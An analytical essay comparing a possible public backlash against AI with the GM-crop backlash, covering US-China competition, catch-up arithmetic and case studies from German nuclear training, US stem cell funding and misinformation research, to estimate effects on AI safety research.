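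A shift in technical leadership to China would have more mixed effects. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Safety researchers can examine these models without asking permission, as the American government's testing centre has done with DeepSeek's. Researchers can also study their internal workings more closely than those of most American models. But the weights don't give them access to the developer's unreleased models or internal records. Anyone can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

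Chinese AI models are spreading even without China taking the lead in AI development. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, reports that at least 16 companies based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. If a backlash made American models scarcer or more expensive, more customers would probably switch. American and European regulators could still require tests of Chinese models that companies under their authority offer as a service, but they could do little about copies that people run themselves.

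Phillips-Robins and colleagues also expect countries that host AI infrastructure to have more say over technical standards, including which safety evaluations developers must run. That seems right for rules about how developers train and secure their models. But the GM experience suggests that a large buyer can also influence rules about products, since Europe affected what Argentina planted while growing almost no GM crops itself.

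### Does slowing down hand the lead to a rival?

The strongest version of the competition argument starts from safety researchers' own concerns and holds that a slowdown meant to reduce risk could increase it. Developers now use their best models to help build the next ones, so a country that falls slightly behind may keep falling further behind. If a backlash slowed the United States but not China, the most dangerous systems would appear in a country where independent critics have little freedom and officials have reasons to hide accidents. Even before then, American companies would face more pressure to skip safety tests as their lead shrank.

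Phillips-Robins and colleagues make several of these points, and compare the danger of secrecy with the conditions that led to the Chernobyl disaster. They want democracies to stay ahead but do not argue for racing. They say that staying ahead requires changing how fast democracies progress relative to other countries, not speeding up AI development overall.

The argument depends heavily on the size of the lead and of the slowdown. Suppose that a rival keeps advancing at the leader's normal speed. The time it needs to catch up is then its current lag divided by the share of speed that the leader gives up:

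| Leader's speed | Rival starts 6 months behind | Rival starts 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 6 months | 9 months |
| 50% of normal | 1 year | 1 year 6 months |
| 90% of normal | 5 years | 7 years 6 months |

The United States would almost certainly lose its lead if it alone halted AI development for two years and China kept going at this pace. If delays to data centres slowed American progress by a tenth, the lead would still last for years. The calculation omits two effects. A rival that learns by distilling American models would also slow down if those models stopped improving, so it would take longer to catch up. But it would catch up sooner if its own models sped up its research.

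China's shortage of chips is the best reason to doubt that it could sustain the leader's normal pace, though American policy could ease that shortage. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Export decisions like that probably matter more to who leads than whether an Ohio town bans data centres.

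Another reply is that rival countries will face public opposition too. This is plausible for democracies such as Canada or India, and even China's government moved cautiously on GM food. It is much less convincing for Chinese AI, because China's government can override local opposition, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note. Cottier and Bye's satellite images show that villages at Horinger were demolished to make room for data centres.

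Large markets can also set rules for foreign suppliers. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model, so a developer that moved abroad would still have to comply unless it gave up its European customers. But such rules mostly cover what a company sells. European officials could test a cargo of soy at the port, but a dangerous model that a foreign developer uses only inside its own laboratory never enters the European market. Market rules therefore help more with fraud or harm to children than with the danger that a foreign developer loses control of an unreleased system.

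Companies also have an interest in exaggerating how easily they could leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to leave. Some companies do move, as BASF did with its plant science headquarters. But when a company threatens to leave, legislators can ask where it would find comparable chips, staff and customers, and how long the move would take.

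## Where does the comparison with GM crops break down?

When BASF stopped developing GM crops for European farmers, hardly any Europeans lost a product they were using, whereas more than a billion people use AI. This and several other differences could make the GM record a bad guide to how a backlash would affect AI safety research, though they don't all suggest the same effect.

### Differences that make a collapse less likely

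Early GM foods offered shoppers almost no benefit. The main exception was the Flavr Savr tomato, which stayed fresh for longer. The American company Calgene launched it in May 1994 and openly labelled it as genetically engineered, and people still bought it, according to Mohorčich. It never made a profit because Calgene knew too little about shipping fruit. GM microbes also make most of the world's insulin, and the public has been friendlier to medical uses like this than to GM food. People seem willing to accept genetic engineering if they get something out of it. A boycott or ban of existing AI products is therefore less likely than it was for GM food. Poor commercial prospects caused much of the damage to GM research, so a similar collapse of company research on AI is also less likely.

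Popularity protects existing products better than future ones, though. A voter could keep using today's chatbot and still want to stop companies from training a more powerful one. Germany's government decided to phase out nuclear power despite its usefulness. After that decision, nuclear power still supplied about 30% of the country's electricity, more than any other source, according to the *Statement on Maintaining Competence in the Field of Nuclear Engineering in Germany* (2004) by ILK, a committee that advised three German states. Households could get the same electricity from other sources, and some AI users might be nearly as happy with an older or foreign model.

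AI also has far more money behind it than GM crops did. Sales of GM seed reached about $2.3 billion in 1999. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is less than a hundredth of what the biggest American technology companies plan to spend on capital projects this year, so politicians have stronger reasons to avoid a freeze. But if investors lost confidence, safety teams that had grown during the boom could face larger cuts.

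Governments want AI for intelligence, weapons and cyber defence, whereas insect-resistant maize had no military use. A government under public pressure might restrict commercial AI while continuing its military projects in secret. This military demand makes a complete halt less likely, but outside researchers might see less of the most dangerous work. The GM controversy provides no evidence about whether this would happen.

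Many AI safety researchers share the public's worry, while most GM scientists defended their technology. A frightened public is therefore more likely to want safety research to grow. This difference may not last, since some scientists were worried about genetic engineering at first too. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg combined DNA from two viruses, but decided not to put it into bacteria in case the bacteria spread to people. In 1975 he organised a meeting of about 140 scientists, lawyers and doctors at Asilomar, in California, which drew up voluntary safety guidelines. By the time GM crops reached Europe, most scientists in the field thought the dangers were manageable. If AI safety researchers also became less worried while the public stayed afraid, they would be in much the same position as GM scientists in 1999.

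### Differences that could make the damage worse

Perhaps close to half of technical AI safety researchers work for the companies the public is angry with. They depend on their employers for salaries, computing power and access to unreleased models. If a company dismissed its safety team, a grant might replace the salaries but not the access to models. In Europe, when seed companies cut their own research, the Commission was still able to pay universities and public institutes to study the risks of GM crops. A fall in AI companies' revenue could therefore do more damage to AI safety research than the seed companies' departure did to biosafety research.

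AI also changes much faster than crops. A new GM crop takes eight to twelve years to develop, so a two-year interruption is about a fifth of that time. If AI developers release a new generation of models every six months, the same interruption could leave safety researchers four generations behind, unless development stops as well. But AI researchers can resume work at any time of year, while plant scientists may have to wait for the next growing season. A short interruption is therefore probably less harmful to AI safety research than to plant science, though a long one is probably more harmful.

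Legislators have a similar difficulty. European governments imposed the moratorium about three years after the first shipments of GM soy. AI can change so much in three years that a new law would restrict systems developers no longer build and miss the ones people should worry about.

### Why one case can't supply probabilities

Estimating how likely a backlash is to shrink research requires knowing how many technologies have met a backlash and how often the research then shrank. GM crops provide one example. Suppose that someone starts by treating every probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and that GM crops are a random case. After seeing research shrink once, their best estimate rises from 50% to 67%. But the chance that the true probability is below some value *p* is now *p*², which gives a 90% range of 22% to 97%, so wide that the forecast is almost useless.

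People compare AI with GM crops because the backlash against the crops was strong and did obvious damage, so the comparison also suffers from selection bias. Suppose 20 technologies had met public hostility and research had collapsed in four of them. Someone looking for a dramatic example would pick one of those four, and might conclude that hostility usually destroys research when it had done so only 20% of the time. Choosing a dramatic case also exaggerates the likely size of the damage.

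In 1976, the year after the Asilomar meeting, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some gene-splicing experiments because residents feared that dangerous organisms would escape. The next year it let them go ahead under local safety rules, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. If Cambridge were our only example, we would expect a backlash against AI to end in a few sensible regulations.

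Nuclear expertise in Germany, stem cell research in the United States and research on online misinformation can't correct this bias, because all three are well known for their losses. They can still help show which parts of the GM story depended on farming. If a pattern from the GM case also appears in these cases, it probably doesn't depend on farming. If it is missing even from cases known for their losses, there is less reason to expect it with AI.

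### Nuclear expertise in Germany

Germany is the closest of the three to a true backlash, because a large protest movement helped to end nuclear power there. ILK reports that 22 universities and 13 technical colleges taught nuclear engineering in 1995, but only 11 and six did in 2002, the year the phase-out became law. Student numbers had fallen, and the industry had finished building reactors and was hardly recruiting. Public opposition may have helped to end reactor building, so the backlash probably still contributed to the decline in teaching.

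But similar concerns arose outside Germany. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Education and Training* (2000), which surveyed almost 200 organisations in 16 countries, described growing concern about a decline in nuclear education in many of the agency's member countries. *CNS Review Meeting 2026* (2026), from the Swiss nuclear regulator ENSI, reports that an international review in April 2026 named the long-term supply of experts as a challenge for Switzerland too, even though it still runs reactors. However, Swiss voters had backed a ban on new reactors in 2017, so Switzerland does not show what would have happened without opposition.

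The German decline then seems to have slowed. *Status and Patterns of European Nuclear Education and its Best Practices* (Khan and Böck, 2008) found that the number of courses was levelling off and that universities were filling professorships. By 2019 the government was funding reactor safety projects at 16 universities and colleges, according to its reply to members of parliament, *Erhalt von Forschungs- und Entwicklungskapazitäten in der Kernforschung* (Bundesregierung, 2019). These projects supported 43 doctoral students in 2018. The government had also run a scheme to preserve expertise since 1996, and its published list adds up to about 100 doctoral students over 22 years.

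Germany kept paying because it still needed people who could judge the safety of reactors in neighbouring countries and dispose of its own waste. Even so, the government's plan for preserving this expertise (Bundesregierung, 2020) acknowledged that the country was already short of specialists. The last reactors closed in April 2023. In February 2026, the three commissions that advise the environment ministry on radiation, reactors and waste made their first joint appeal. *Competences for preparedness, safety and progress* (SSK, RSK and ESK, 2026) warned that the country had been losing its expertise for years.

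Many of the people who give such warnings would benefit from more funding. For example, Kompetenzverbund Kerntechnik's *Entwicklungen und Bedarfe der Reaktorsicherheit* (2025) says that whole specialisms are disappearing, and it has authors from a reactor company and several publicly funded institutes. *Stärkung der Universitäten in nuklearen Fächern* (2026), from German nuclear chemists at the GDCh, gives more mixed details. One radiochemistry professorship took over ten years to set up and will probably change subject when its holder retires, and Mannheim has abolished another. But Berlin has filled a vacancy, and universities have made three other appointments, in effect with federal money. Munich created a professorship of nuclear technology in October 2025, according to MLZ's *Christian Reiter appointed professor* (2025). Public money has kept the field alive at a smaller size, but it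 is still slowly losing specialists.

### Stem cell research in the United States

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. ITIF (2012), an American think tank, calls this a ban, but Furman, Murray and Stern point out in an early draft of *Growing Stem Cells* that the policy allowed the first federal funding of such research. Scientists could still use private money for newer lines. The final version of the study (2012) used publication data to estimate what Americans would have produced without the limits. As ITIF reports, output was 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and the later recovery came mainly from elite institutions and from Americans who worked with foreign partners.

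The limits also made the work more expensive. Scientists who used private money for newer cell lines needed a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment, according to The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*. One of them, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, said he was limiting his effort in the field. In response, California voters approved $3 billion of public money in November 2004, too late to explain the start of the recovery. Science 2.0, an opinionated science site, considers this response wasteful.

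The American dispute over embryo research was about the moral status of embryos, and many Americans supported the research. It is better evidence of how scientists respond to losing funding than of how the public behaves.

### Research on online misinformation

The Stanford Internet Observatory opened in 2019 to study the abuse of social media. In 2020 it helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, which reported 4,832 web addresses to platforms as possible election misinformation. The platforms labelled, removed or restricted 35% of them. Republicans in Congress accused the researchers of helping the government censor conservatives and demanded their records, and activists sued. The Foundation for Freedom Online, which now attacks AI safety researchers, had spread the claim that the partnership censored 22 million tweets, although that was roughly the number the researchers had collected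 to study.

By June 2024 most of the observatory's staff had left or were leaving, and Stanford had spent millions of dollars on legal costs, according to The Washington Post. Stanford denied dismantling the observatory and said that the founding grants were running out, so the attacks may not have been the only cause. The observatory gave up its research on elections but continued its work on child safety, which was much less controversial.

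Other groups carried on, including the partnership's co-leaders at the University of Washington. But in April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, said it would no longer fund research on fighting misinformation if the research could be used to restrict Americans' free speech, and began cancelling grants. Researchers also lost access to data. Twitter stopped providing it for free in 2023 and reportedly quoted $42,000 a month for its cheapest large package, and Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle in 2024. The companies also had commercial reasons for these changes, but the changes left outsiders less able to check on them.

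Most Americans had probably never heard of the observatory. A few politicians and campaigners seriously damaged it without the public broadly opposing it, which makes the lack of public support for the current campaign against AI safety researchers less reassuring.

### Which patterns recur?

| Pattern in GM research | German nuclear expertise | American stem cell research | Misinformation research |
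|---|---|---|---|
| Research shrinks while still legal | Yes, but much of the decline came before the phase-out law | Yes | Yes |
| Opposition adds costs | Little evidence | Separate laboratories | Legal fees |
| Public money replaces only part of the loss | Yes | Unclear, as California's money came after the recovery began | Federal funders withdrew |
| The strongest institutions hold on best | Unclear | Yes | No |
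| Damage lasts for many years | Yes | Mostly not | Too early to tell |

The most consistent pattern is that research can shrink without a ban. The immediate cause was different each time: seed companies expected no sales, nuclear students expected no jobs, stem cell scientists lost access to grants, and Stanford faced lawsuits. Knowing what an AI safety group depends on is therefore more useful for predicting how a backlash would affect it than knowing how unpopular AI has become.

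The GM record suggests that large, rich organisations cope best, but Stanford's example is a reason not to rely on this. Stanford had many other activities to protect, and it did not keep a small research group that it could easily have afforded. AI companies are in a similar position, since only a few per cent of their employees work on safety. A company could cut a controversial safety team to protect the rest of its business, even if the team cost little.

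Recovery seems to depend on whether researchers can keep working in or near their field in the meantime. American stem cell scientists could work on existing cell lines or related problems and then return, whereas a German university that closes a nuclear engineering chair may need a decade to replace it. AI safety researchers can usually find other work in machine learning, and machine-learning researchers can move into safety. AI safety would therefore probably recover from a short backlash more like stem cell research than like nuclear engineering. During a long backlash, it could still lose the few people experienced enough to train others.

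Other GM lessons are specific to farming and food. Activists could destroy a year's evidence with garden shears because the trial crops grew in fields, and neighbours objected to trials because pollen travels. Supermarkets could remove GM ingredients from their own-brand food without customers noticing, while an office that removed AI would have to do some of its work another way. European trials fell by more than three quarters partly because of EU approval rules and because the industry had almost nothing to sell there yet, so the drop is not a sensible estimate of how far AI safety research might fall.
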